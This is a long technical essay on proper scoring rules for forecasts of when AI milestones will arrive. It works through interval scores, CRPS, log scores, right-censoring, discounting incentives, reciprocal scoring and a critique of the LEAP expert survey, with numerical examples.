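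The score works only for a range with equal probability on each side. The invented curve puts 10% before 2029 and 30% after 2045, so the score can't be used for the range between those dates. An organiser can still score the two dates by pinball loss, with 2029 as the 10% date and 2045 as the 70% date.

Checking how often forecast ranges contain the outcome and, separately, comparing their widths can mislead, as a simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows. They generated a series whose uncertainty changed from step to step, then used each of three methods to make 100,000 forecasts of the next value, each a 95% range. The ranges from all three methods contained the outcome about 95% of the time.

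| Method | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges from the true distribution at each step | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| One fixed range from the long-run record | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Ranges built to be as narrow as possible on average | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method had the right hit rate and the smallest width, but a worse score than the first. It kept its width small by shrinking its range to a single point whenever the uncertainty was greatest. A forecaster of AI milestones could do the same by giving wide ranges for the easy milestones and a single year for the hardest. Her overall hit rate might look perfect, but the interval score would penalise her heavily on the hard milestones.

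Many forecasters give a median and several ranges. The weighted interval score combines them. For a median m and K ranges it is

WIS = [½ |y − m| + (α₁/2) IS₁ + … + (α_K/2) IS_K] / (K + ½),

where IS₁ is the interval score of the first range and α₁ is the probability outside it. With a median and one 80% range, A scores (4 + 4.2)/1.5, about 5.5, and B scores (1 + 1.4)/1.5, which is 1.6. The numerators are the sums of the three pinball losses, 8.2 and 2.4.

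The weighted interval score is in years, and an organiser can split it into parts. Of A's 5.5 years, 2.1 come from the width of her range and 3.3 from dates that were too late. B's 1.6 splits into 0.9 for width and 0.7 for lateness. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) uses this split to explain why one influenza model beat another. Their ranges for the share of doctor's visits due to flu-like illness were similar in width, but the better model averaged 0.25 percentage points and the other 0.35, because the other missed more often. In the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases and deaths in the United States, each team gave a median and eleven ranges, from 10% to 98%.

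### The score for the whole curve

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, needs the forecaster's complete curve:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt.

The symbol 1{t ≥ y} equals 1 for dates t on or after the arrival date y, and 0 before it. At each date, the integrand is the squared difference between this value and the probability the forecaster gave to the milestone having arrived by then. This is the Brier score, the same squared penalty under which someone who believes 30% does best by answering 30%. CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline.

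We assume straight lines join the three dates, starting at 0% at the start of 2025 and ending at 100% in 2100, because the dates alone don't determine a curve.

| Deadline | Arrived? | A's probability | A's penalty | B's probability | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | no | 3.3% | 0.001 | 10% | 0.010 |
| 2030 | yes | 21.4% | 0.617 | 53.6% | 0.215 |
| 2040 | yes | 58% | 0.176 | 90% | 0.010 |
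| 2060 | yes | 90% | 0.010 | 93.3% | 0.004 |

Summed over all dates, A's CRPS is 7.1 years and B's is 2.2. A did slightly better at deadlines before 2027, because she rightly doubted that the milestone would arrive by then, but this makes little difference to the totals. Half of her score comes from 2028 to 2035, when the milestone had already arrived and her probability was still rising from 10% to 50%. Another 2.6 years come from 2035 to 2060.

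CRPS can also be built from pinball losses. Take a probability τ whose stated date q falls after the arrival y. Twice its pinball loss is 2(1 − τ)(q − y). The gap q − y consists of all the dates t between y and q, and a date t comes before q exactly when F(t) is below τ. Now add up the losses for all values of τ, collecting them date by date. Each date t after the arrival collects the integral of 2(1 − τ) from τ = F(t) to τ = 1, which is (1 − F(t))², the Brier penalty for that date. Dates before the arrival collect F(t)² by the same argument. So

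CRPS = 2 ∫ (pinball loss at τ) dτ, from τ = 0 to τ = 1.

The weighted interval score approximates CRPS by averaging twice the pinball loss over the probabilities the organiser asked about. Three probabilities give a rough approximation, with scores of 5.5 and 1.6 years where CRPS gives 7.1 and 2.2. With the 23 probabilities used by the Forecast Hub, Bracher and colleagues found that the two scores agreed almost perfectly across 26 influenza models.

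If a forecaster names a single date d, F jumps from 0 to 1 at d. The squared gap is then 1 between d and the arrival date and 0 everywhere else, so CRPS equals the absolute error |y − d|. A forecaster who said only "2035" would score 8 years, compared with 7.1 for A, whose median was also 2035. CRPS can therefore rank people who give a single year alongside those who give a curve.

A single date sometimes scores better than a distribution by luck. If B had said only "2029", he would have scored 2.0, slightly better than the 2.2 for his curve. But he had good reason to give the curve, because by his own beliefs before the event, the expected score was 7.25 years for "2029" and 5.6 for the curve.

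These expectations come from a second formula for CRPS, which holds when the forecast has a finite mean:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

X and X′ are two dates drawn independently from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between X and the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between X and X′. The score is 15.4 − 8.3 = 7.1 for A and 7.8 − 5.6 = 2.2 for B. The second term is also the score a forecaster expects if her curve is right. The formula is useful for timeline models that produce thousands of simulated arrival dates, because the organiser can calculate the score from a sample without fitting a curve.

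CRPS is not very sensitive to the far tail. If A moved 1% of her probability from dates before 2100 to the year 2200, the extra penalty after 2100 would be only 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 years, although her mean date would move by more than a year. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, report a general theorem that for essentially any proper score and any given forecast, another forecast with a different kind of tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the first. A good average score is therefore little reason to trust someone's 1% or 99% date.

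### The log score

The log score is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the forecaster's probability density on the date the milestone arrived. At the start of 2027, A's curve was rising by 3.3 percentage points a year and B's by 13.3, so A scores −ln 0.033 = 3.40 and B scores −ln 0.133 = 2.01. The difference, 1.39, is the logarithm of 4, because B's density was four times A's.

The difference in scores means that a reader who had thought A's and B's curves equally likely to be right should now favour B's by 4 to 1. Gneiting and Raftery credit this interpretation to the statistician I. J. Good, who called the difference the weight of evidence. Odds of 4 to 1 are modest evidence, and one arrival date rarely gives much more unless one of the forecasters had almost ruled it out.

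To see that the log score is proper, suppose the forecaster believes the density g but reports f. This worsens her expected score by −∫ g ln(f/g). Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, the integral ∫ g ln(f/g) is at most ∫ (f − g), which is zero because both densities integrate to 1. A dishonest report can therefore never improve her expected score.

The logarithm is necessary because a simpler rule, which rewards each forecaster with the probability she placed within a year of the arrival date, can favour overconfident forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery tested the equivalent rule on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the north-west of North America, each a bell curve whose width they could scale. The original curves were too narrow, with typical errors about 1.55 times the stated spread. CRPS was best when they made the curves 1.62 times as wide, and the log score when they made them 2.41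 times as wide. The simpler rule's score was best when they shrank the curves to 0.02 times their original width, which amounts to naming a single value with near certainty.

#### Nearness

The log score depends only on the density at the outcome, so it gives no credit for probability placed nearby. Suppose one forecaster had been certain that the milestone would arrive during 2028, and another that it would arrive during 2090. Both gave 2027 a density of zero, so both have an infinite log score, but their CRPS values are 1.3 years and 63.3 years.

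The first forecaster gave the actual date, 2027, no chance, yet she has a better CRPS than B, who gave it a substantial probability. Whether that is a fault in the score depends on its purpose. For a government, a plan for 2028 is nearly as useful as a plan for 2027, so her forecast would have served it well. A reader deciding whose understanding of AI to trust should be more worried that she was certain and wrong. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a score should give credit for near misses. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability at the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, and he proved that the log score is essentially the only smooth proper score with that property. Meteorologists have generally wanted credit for near misses.

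Bracher and colleagues give an example from epidemiology where the two principles rank two forecasts in opposite orders. The first forecast of a count has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The actual count is 190. The first forecast is wider, so it gives 190 a slightly higher probability and gets a better log score (9.37 against 9.69). The second is closer to the actual count and gets a better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9). If the count were hospital beds needed, a manager who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds with the first forecast and 128 with the second.

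#### Very low densities

A forecaster who gives the outcome zero density gets an infinite log score, and her average stays infinite however good her other forecasts are. The influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cut the score off at 10 to limit this penalty, but Bracher and colleagues note that this kind of cut-off makes the score improper. Two of the challenge's 26 models did well on the interval scores and very badly on the log score, because they were accurate in the centre but gave almost no probability to the tails.

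Metaculus instead adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every density before taking the logarithm, according to its *Scores FAQ*. On a question whose whole range counts as one unit, this limits the worst score to −ln 0.01, or 4.6.

The air-pressure forecasts show the same sensitivity. The log score favoured much wider curves than CRPS did because the stated spread was close to zero in some cases, and only heavy widening kept those cases from ruining the average. The log score suits an organiser who wants to punish false certainty, but CRPS is safer for one who expects occasional careless entries, which are common in surveys.

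The log score has a further drawback for surveys that ask for three dates, because someone has to supply the density between and beyond those dates. A's 3.3% a year comes from spreading her first 10% evenly between 2025 and 2028. If her density had instead started at zero and climbed steadily until 2028, it would have been 4.4% a year at the start of 2027, and her log score would have been 3.11. If the software had assumed that nothing could happen before the middle of 2027, her score would have been infinite, although she had said nothing about 2027. Bracher and colleagues see no justifiable way to approximate the log score for outcomes beyond the outermost stated dates. With 10% and 90% dates, one outcome in five falls there even for a calibrated forecaster. Pinball losses don't require a density, because they use only the dates she gave.

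#### Units

Changing the unit of time changes the scores but not who did better. If the organiser measures time in months instead of years, each density is divided by 12 and every log score rises by ln 12, about 2.48, so the gap between A and B stays at 1.39. Because a log score depends on the unit, and is negative when the density is above 1 per unit of time, one person's score means little without another to compare it with. CRPS is measured in the unit of time, so in months A's score is 85 and B's is 26, and their ratio stays the same.

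### Calendar years or the logarithm of the wait

An organiser might want a scale that, unlike a change of unit, stretches some parts of the time axis more than others. In calendar years, the gap between waiting one year and waiting two counts as much as the gap between 30 and 31, whereas on a logarithmic scale it counts as much as the gap between 30 and 60. Many people's intuitions about AI timelines are closer to the logarithmic scale.

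The organiser can multiply the squared gap at each date by a weight before adding up. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, shows that this is the same as stretching the time axis by that weight and scoring in the ordinary way. Scoring the logarithm of the wait gives each date a weight of one divided by the years since the forecast, so a deadline 20 years away has a tenth of the weight of a deadline two years away.

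If the milestone arrives in 2027, B scores better than A on both scales. If it arrives at the start of 2033, eight years after the forecasts, the two scales give conflicting rankings.

| Score, for arrival in 2033 | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, calendar years | 3.7 | 2.2 | B |
| CRPS, logarithm of the wait | 0.29 | 0.38 | A |
| Log score, calendar years | 2.86 | 3.31 | A |
| Log score, logarithm of the wait | 0.78 | 1.23 | A |

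Each forecaster made one large mistake. A put too much probability on the years after 2035, and B put half of his on dates before 2029. In calendar years, A's mistake spans 25 years, from 2035 to 2060, while B's spans only four, from 2029 to 2033, when his forecast wrongly implied that the milestone had probably arrived. On a logarithmic scale, A's 25 years are a 3.5-fold increase in the wait, or 1.25 units, and B's four years are a doubling, or 0.69 units. B's mistake therefore counts for much more relative to A's than it does in calendar years.

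The log scores of A and B differ by 0.45 on both scales. If φ is any smooth, increasing change of scale, the density on the new scale is f(y)/φ′(y), where φ′(y) is the rate of stretching at the outcome, so the log score becomes −ln f(y) + ln φ′(y). The added term depends only on the outcome, so it cancels when one forecaster's score is subtracted from another's. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) proves this and gives an example in which the ranking of two wind speed forecasts under CRPS reverses when the speeds are cubed to give wind power.

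CRPS has no mathematically correct time scale, so the choice depends on what the score is for. Calendar years suit a ministry that needs a fixed period to prepare. If it is told 2035 and the milestone arrives in 2033, it loses two years of preparation, whenever the forecast was made. The logarithm of the wait suits a judge who wants to know how well people understand the pace of progress. Suppose a forecaster reasons that a milestone needs ten more doublings of some measured ability. If she gets the doubling time wrong by 20%, her estimate of the wait is also wrong by 20%, whether the doublings take months or years. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) make the same argument about epidemics, showing that the error on a logarithmic scale is close to a percentage error and measures how well a forecaster judged the growth rate.

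On a logarithmic scale, the step from one day to ten days counts as much as the step from one year to ten, which is a problem for short waits. Bosse and colleagues add a small constant before taking logarithms. Adding one year to every wait would keep differences of days from mattering and, by their rule of thumb, would have little effect on waits longer than five years.

The organiser has to convert the dates before scoring, because taking the logarithm of a finished CRPS makes it improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models came out best with this score. Dividing each error by the actual wait, to get a percentage, is also generally improper. Suppose a forecaster must name one date and thinks the milestone will take either 2 years, with probability p, or 20. If she names w years, with w between 2 and 20, her expected percentage error is p(w − 2)/2 + (1 − p)(20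 − w)/20. This rises with w whenever p is above 1/11, so she minimises her expected error by naming 2 years even if she gives it only a 10% chance. Scoring this way encourages forecasters to name earlier dates than they believe.

The scale matters even more when the organiser averages scores over many milestones. If a forecaster's distribution is normal and correct, her expected CRPS is its standard deviation divided by the square root of π. This is 0.56 years for a milestone with a standard deviation of one year, and 8.5 years for one with a standard deviation of 15 years. The distant milestone then affects the average as much as fifteen near ones. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that averages of CRPS give more weight to more uncertain outcomes, and they propose a scaled version that doesn't. Bosse and colleagues object that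 the scaled version has no simple interpretation and prefer to transform the outcomes.

In their own data, from seven models that forecast COVID-19 across 32 European locations, switching to a logarithmic scale mostly preserved the models' ranking on any single forecast. The ranking changed considerably once they averaged scores over places and dates, because large countries and epidemic peaks no longer dominated the average. Switching to a logarithmic scale would probably have the same effect in a contest that mixed "AI folds laundry" with "AI automates every occupation".

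Waghmare and Ziegel point out that all proper scores rank the perfect forecaster best, but can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even after infinitely many outcomes. More data would therefore not settle which score to use, so an organiser should choose the score and the scale before seeing any forecasts, according to what the forecasts are for.

### When the curve never reaches 100%

All the CRPS figures for A and B depend on the assumption that both were certain of arrival by 2100. Many forecasters of AI milestones are not certain of arrival at all. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, a 2026 paper, writes CRPS as two separate integrals, which makes the resulting problem easy to see:

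CRPS = ∫ F(t)² dt up to the arrival date + ∫ (1 − F(t))² dt from the arrival date onwards.

Suppose a third forecaster, C, gives "never" a 20% chance and multiplies each of B's probabilities by 0.8, so her curve levels off at 80%. After 2100 the second integrand is 0.2², or 0.04, in every year. The penalty grows by 4 years per century without limit, so C's CRPS is infinite. Someone who gave "never" a 90% chance would also have an infinite score. CRPS therefore couldn't distinguish between them, although C was much closer to the truth. Gneiting and Raftery say that CRPS is strictly proper only for distributions with a finite mean, and a date distribution with any probability on "never" doesn't have one.

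Scoring the logarithm of the wait does not solve the problem. The yearly penalty is then inversely proportional to the wait, but the total still grows without limit, though more slowly. The weighted interval score also fails if the organiser asks for a 90% date, because C doesn't have one.

The usual remedy is to stop the integral at a fixed horizon, such as 2100. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) shows that the score then depends only on the part of the curve before the horizon, and that it also works when the event may never occur. An organiser can treat "never" and "after 2100" as the same answer. For pinball loss, the organiser enters 2100 as C's 90% date, which gives her a loss of 0.1 × 73, or 7.3. The cut-off score remains proper and rewards honesty about every date before 2100, but it can't distinguish someone who expects the milestone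 in 2101 from someone who thinks it will never come.

The horizon can decide the ranking. With arrival in 2027 and a horizon of 2100, C's CRPS is 6.7 years and A's is 7.1, so C does better. After 2100, A's curve is at 100% and her score stops growing, while C's grows by 0.04 a year and overtakes A's about nine years later. With a horizon of 2110, C scores 7.14 and A scores 7.08, so A does better. An organiser who picked the horizon after the milestone had arrived could pick the winner, so the question has to specify the horizon from the start.

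Instead of using a sharp cut-off, an organiser could let the weight on each date fall by about 3% a year from the date of the forecast, much as an economist discounts future costs. Gneiting and Raftery note that CRPS remains strictly proper for every distribution on the real line if the weight on each date is positive and the weights have a finite total. With this weighting, C's 20% on "never" adds only 0.14 years to her score for the time after 2100, and she does better than A. The organiser would have to announce the rate in advance, since a slow enough decline would put A ahead again.

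The log score needs no horizon if the milestone arrives. C's density at the start of 2027 was 0.8 × 13.3%, or 10.7% a year, so her log score is 2.24, compared with 2.01 for B. Her doubt that the milestone would ever arrive added a fixed penalty of −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

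## Scoring a distribution while the milestone is still pending

Most AI milestones in surveys have not arrived yet, so anyone scoring the forecasts knows only that those dates are later than today. Statisticians call such dates right-censored. Similarly, when a medical trial ends with some patients still alive, researchers know when the other patients died but have only a minimum survival time for the rest.

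Scoring only the milestones that have arrived so far favours forecasters who expect everything soon. Suppose that at the end of 2023 two forecasters, D and E, considered the same ten milestones. D gave each a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and E gave each a 4% chance. By that date, one milestone has arrived. D looks much better than E on that milestone, but D's probabilities implied three arrivals and E's implied fewer than one, so E was closer over all ten.

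This way of scoring also gives forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities. If a score counts only when the milestone arrives by the end of 2026, a forecaster does best to answer as if she knew that it would. Her best report for each date is her real probability divided by her probability for the end of 2026. D would write 17%, 50% and 100%, and E would write 25%, 50% and 100%. Although they disagree strongly, they would submit nearly the same curve, and E, the sceptic, would give the higher chance for 2024.

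*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that 7 of the site's 41 questions about AI dates had resolved, 6 of them earlier than predicted and 5 before the community's 25% date. This pattern doesn't show that forecasters expect AI too late, because calibrated forecasts would also produce it. If the community gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by today and it has already arrived, it must have done so before its 25% date. The post therefore also checked all 41 questions, including those still pending. The community had given four of them a 25–50% chance of resolving by that time, and one of the four had, which is about what those probabilities imply.

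Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have the same problem. "Will it arrive by 2030?" can resolve as yes in 2026 but can't resolve as no until 2030. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, a study of Metaculus, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) avoided this by keeping only questions whose answers had to be known by the time they collected their data.

### A review date for every question

The repair is to fix a review date T for every question in advance and to score every forecast up to that date, whether or not the milestone has come:

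S = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt, from the date of the forecast to T.

This is the CRPS with a fixed horizon, the same kind used to handle forecasters who give "never" some probability. If the milestone is still pending, 1{t ≥ y} is 0 at every date up to T, so the score penalizes whatever probability the forecaster put on arrival by then. Approximating the integral with one deadline a year gives the following penalties for D and E on a single milestone.

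| End of | D's F | E's F | D's penalty, still pending | E's penalty, still pending | D's penalty, arrival in 2026 | E's penalty, arrival in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5% | 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 2025 | 15% | 2% | 0.0225 | 0.0004 | 0.0225 | 0.0004 |
| 2026 | 30% | 4% | 0.0900 | 0.0016 | 0.4900 | 0.9216 |
| Total | | | 0.115 | 0.002 | 0.515 | 0.922 |

With one of the ten milestones reached in 2026 and nine still pending, E is ahead of D, 0.94 to 1.55 (lower is better). If three had arrived in 2026, D would have been ahead, 2.35 to 2.78. The two would tie at an arrival rate of about 22%. On any single pending milestone, whoever gave the lowest probabilities scores best, so an organiser needs many milestones before the ranking is very informative.

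The score is proper for the part of the curve up to T. Take any date t before the review. By T the organiser knows whether the milestone had arrived by t, so the squared gap at t is a Brier penalty on a settled yes-or-no question. If the forecaster believes F and reports G, her expected penalty at that date is

F(1 − G)² + (1 − F)G² = F(1 − F) + (G − F)².

She can't change F(1 − F), so she minimizes her expected penalty by setting G equal to F. Over all dates up to T, reporting G instead of F raises that penalty by the sum of the squared differences between the two curves. For D and E, this is 0.04² + 0.13² + 0.26², or 0.086. D expects a penalty of 0.385 for her own curve and 0.471 for E's.

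A forecaster's beliefs about dates after the cut-off don't affect her score, as with any fixed horizon. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* reaches this result with a general method, which merges every outcome after the cut-off into a single outcome, "not yet", and then applies an ordinary proper score to the merged forecast. A forecast with the same expected score as her true curve therefore has to match that curve only up to the cut-off.

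An early review gives limited feedback on a survey that asks for 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Linear interpolation between D's points puts her 10% date in the middle of 2025. E's falls after the review at the end of 2026, so the organiser enters it as the end of 2026. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, D's pinball loss on her 10% date is 0.1 × 1.5, or 0.15 years, and E's is zero. Both forecasters' medians and 90% dates fall after the review, so all four score zero. An organiser who wants feedback within a few years should also ask for probabilities at dates a few years away.

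The scorer must also keep scoring forecasts after the milestone arrives, until T. If she stopped at the arrival, she would penalize forecasters only for placing probability too early, not too late, and everyone would get the best score by answering 0%.

### Scores from survival analysis

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times until death, mechanical failure or loan default, has its own scores for pending cases. The log score adapts easily. If the event has happened, the score is −ln f(y) as usual. If it hasn't, the score is −ln(1 − F(T)), where 1 − F(T) is the probability the forecaster gave that the event would not happen by time T. D gave a 70% probability that the milestone would not arrive by the end of 2026, and E gave 96%, so if it is still pending then, their scores are 0.36 and 0.04. If it arrives during 2026 and the organiser counts by whole years, D scores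 1.90, having given that year 15%, and E scores 3.91, having given it 2%.

The differences between these scores show how much a reader should learn from each outcome. A milestone that is still pending favours E by 0.96 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1, while an arrival in 2026 favours D by 7.5 to 1. Ten such milestones, all still pending, would favour E by about 23 to 1 if they were independent, but AI milestones are not, because one general slowdown could delay all of them.

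Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that this censored log score is proper. They also showed that a false forecast scores worse by the sum of two penalties, one for misjudging whether the event will happen before the cut-off and one for misplacing its date if it does.

The censored version of CRPS has been more problematic. *Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) used millions of health records, most of them from patients who were still alive, to predict when patients would die. Models trained on the log score gave very wide curves, so the paper proposed a score called Survival-CRPS. For a patient who is still alive, it adds up F² up to the date doctors last saw the patient. For a patient who has died, it adds up F² until death and (1 − F)² from then on, without limit.

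Rindt and colleagues showed that a forecaster can game this score. Suppose the cut-off is the end of 2026 and E believes the probability that the milestone has arrived will stay at 4% for the following ten years. If it arrives in 2026, her honest curve adds a penalty of 0.92 for each of those years, or 9.2 in all. If she instead writes that arrival is certain by 1 January 2027, those years add no penalty. If the milestone doesn't arrive by the cut-off, the later years aren't scored. Writing 100% can therefore only help her, and the same is true for every forecaster, regardless of what they believe.

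The weights in a weighted CRPS have to be the same whatever happens. Avati and colleagues had argued that their score was proper because it was a weighted CRPS with a weight of one wherever the outcome was observed, but it gives the years after the cut-off a weight of one if the patient died before the cut-off and zero if not. Rindt and colleagues worked out that a fixed weight would give an integral that stops at the cut-off in both cases, exactly as in the review-date score.

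Survival-CRPS can score a false distribution much better than the true one. In a simulation by Rindt and colleagues, the true hazard was 1% per unit of time until everyone remaining died at 200 units, and observation lasted only about 10 units on average. A false curve with a hazard of 4% got a Survival-CRPS of 1.6, while the true curve got 3.9 (lower is better). The censored log score correctly ranked the true curve ahead of the false one.

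Avati and colleagues' calibration check has a similar fault. To compare the predicted and observed shares of patients who died by a given date, they dropped patients whose records ended before that date while they were still alive, but kept patients who had died before it. Suppose that of 100 patients, 20 die within a year, 40 leave during it and 40 remain. The check would drop the 40 who left and count 20 deaths among 60 patients, or 33%. If deaths and departures both came at a steady rate, the true chance of dying within the year was about 26%. A curve that forecasts death too early could pass this check, so passing it is weak support for the paper's conclusion that Survival-CRPS made forecasts sharper without harming calibration.

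An organiser who sets one review date for all her questions knows how long she will track each milestone, unless tracking can end without warning, for instance because the maintainers of a benchmark stop running it. If the milestone arrives first, she doesn't know how long tracking would otherwise have lasted. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* recommends weighting the squared gap between forecast and outcome at each date after the arrival by the chance that tracking would have lasted until then. If a benchmark still running when the milestone arrived had a 50% chance of running two years later, the squared gap at that later date counts half. This works only if the end of tracking is unrelated to the arrival date, so it fails if maintainers retire a benchmark because models are about to saturate it.

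### Rewards that come with the event

A proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster values a given reward equally whatever the outcome, but people usually prefer to be paid sooner. Hoga and Lehmann show that if the organiser scores and rewards each forecast as soon as the event occurs, a forecaster who discounts the future gives extra weight to the cases in which the event comes early, because she is paid sooner in those cases. On a yes-or-no question, if she values a score paid on arrival w times as much as one paid at the deadline, her best report is w times the odds she believes.

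Under CRPS, the best report for a forecaster who discounts the future multiplies her probability for each date by the discount factor for that date, then rescales the total to 100%. Suppose she believes the hazard is a constant 5% a year, which puts her median about 14 years away, and she discounts the future at 5% a year. With a very distant horizon, her best report is a constant hazard of 10% a year, which puts her reported median about 7 years away.

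Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus, which awards reputation points soon after a question resolves. They compared 775 questions that could be settled only on a scheduled date, such as election results, with 798 questions about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters gave a 25% probability, the scheduled events occurred 23.2% of the time and the others 17.1%. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared how each of 202 active forecasters did on the two groups of questions, weighted so that both groups covered similar topics. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if the event could come early.

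The forecasts are clearly too high, but impatience may not be the main reason. For impatience to raise a forecast from 32.9% to 36.4%, a forecaster would have to value points awarded on arrival about 17% more than points awarded at the deadline. The median forecast horizon in the data was only 118 days, so this would take a very steep discount rate. People may instead overestimate how often things change. Hoga and Lehmann think a cognitive bias unlikely, because forecasts were too low on questions that could resolve early only as "no", such as whether some state of affairs would last until a deadline. But overestimating change would also make those forecasts too low.

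Other scoring rules create the same incentive by accident. Some forecasting sites have multiplied a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the time the question was open in which she took part. If a question due to run for 100 days resolves after 10, someone who forecast throughout gets credit for full participation instead of 10%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that this rule is not proper and that it encourages high early probabilities for events that would end the question. The paper reports that forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 broadly resembled those a dishonest forecaster would have submitted.

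Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies: raising later rewards to offset the discounting, offering no rewards, correcting the forecasts afterwards, and paying everyone on a fixed date. They prefer the fixed date, which is simple and needs no estimate of anyone's impatience, though they note that it loses detail about timing between the dates.

Yearly reviews let an organiser score much of a distribution before the milestone arrives. At the end of each year, the organiser gives the forecaster a penalty equal to the squared difference between her probability that the milestone would have arrived by then and the outcome, which is 1 if it has arrived and 0 if it hasn't. She may care less about the penalty for 2035 than the one for 2027, but she discounts it equally in every outcome, so she still does best by reporting what she believes. She also has no reason to misreport her beliefs about 2050,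 but she has little reason to think carefully about a date so far away.

### Forecasting the other forecasters

To reward careful work on distant questions before they resolve, an organiser needs something other than the outcome to score forecasts against. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed using other people's forecasts. The organiser divides people with strong forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate, and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast.

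Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with an example in which three people win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could win by all doing serious work and answering 500 million, but they could also win by all answering zero without doing any work. If everyone knows that one of them always works hard, and that hard work leads everyone who does it to the same answer, the other two can win only by working hard as well.

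Karger and colleagues discuss other ways the method can fail. A forecaster may think that the other group is biased and copy the bias. She may agree on answers with friends in the other group. She may also know something that she expects the other group to miss, in which case she does best to ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest large groups as a remedy. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

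Large teams don't help if a forecaster's advantage is her judgement. If she expects high-level machine intelligence by 2032 but thinks the other group's median will be 2045, reciprocal scoring rewards her for writing 2045. If the whole group shares a mistake about AI, the method rewards everyone for repeating it.

Karger and colleagues tested rewarding forecasters for matching a panel of superforecasters. They used ten questions that would be settled within a month, such as COVID-19 case numbers and oil prices, and randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for matching the panel, and the third had prizes drawn by lot. The typical error scores of the groups' median forecasts were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. Rewarding people for matching the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, and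 better than awarding prizes at random.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about date distributions. Participants also gave 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles, and across these and the median, the people scored against the panel did slightly but significantly worse than those scored on accuracy. But Karger and colleagues scored each quantile by its squared distance from the outcome, which is not a proper score. If the answer is 75, quantiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 get a total of 1,125, while giving 80 for all five gets 125. The measure favours people who state no uncertainty, so it can't show which group gave better distributions.

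The experiment also tested a different arrangement from the one Karger and colleagues recommend. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants tried to match a separate expert panel, not each other. The panel's members had earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a comparable record on questions about AI in 2050.

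*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes another use of the idea, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. The organisers asked people to predict each other's forecasts, hoping to learn who understood the opposing arguments. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted others best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth who did worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may have understood the arguments better, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own estimate was close to the typical one would have predicted the others well without understanding the arguments.

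### Letting a later panel decide

Some milestones are so loosely defined that experts could disagree about whether they had arrived. An organiser can ask a panel to vote later on whether such a milestone has arrived, and score forecasts against the vote. The forecasts are then predictions of the vote, and a reader who forgets this can misread them badly, as happened with LEAP.

In its first survey wave, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, completes years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant without transformative impact. The survey asked panelists to forecast what percentage of the panel, known as LEAP, would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for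 the general level of AI progress. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

The institute had asked for a share of votes, but its report on the results, published in November 2025, described the question in two other ways. It said that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario, while a footnote described the question as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

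In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Bouchard (2025) first objected that the report had dropped the words "best matching" and that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. One of the report's authors agreed to restore the qualifier, and said in response to the second objection that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. On 20 November Bouchard added that a vote share is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

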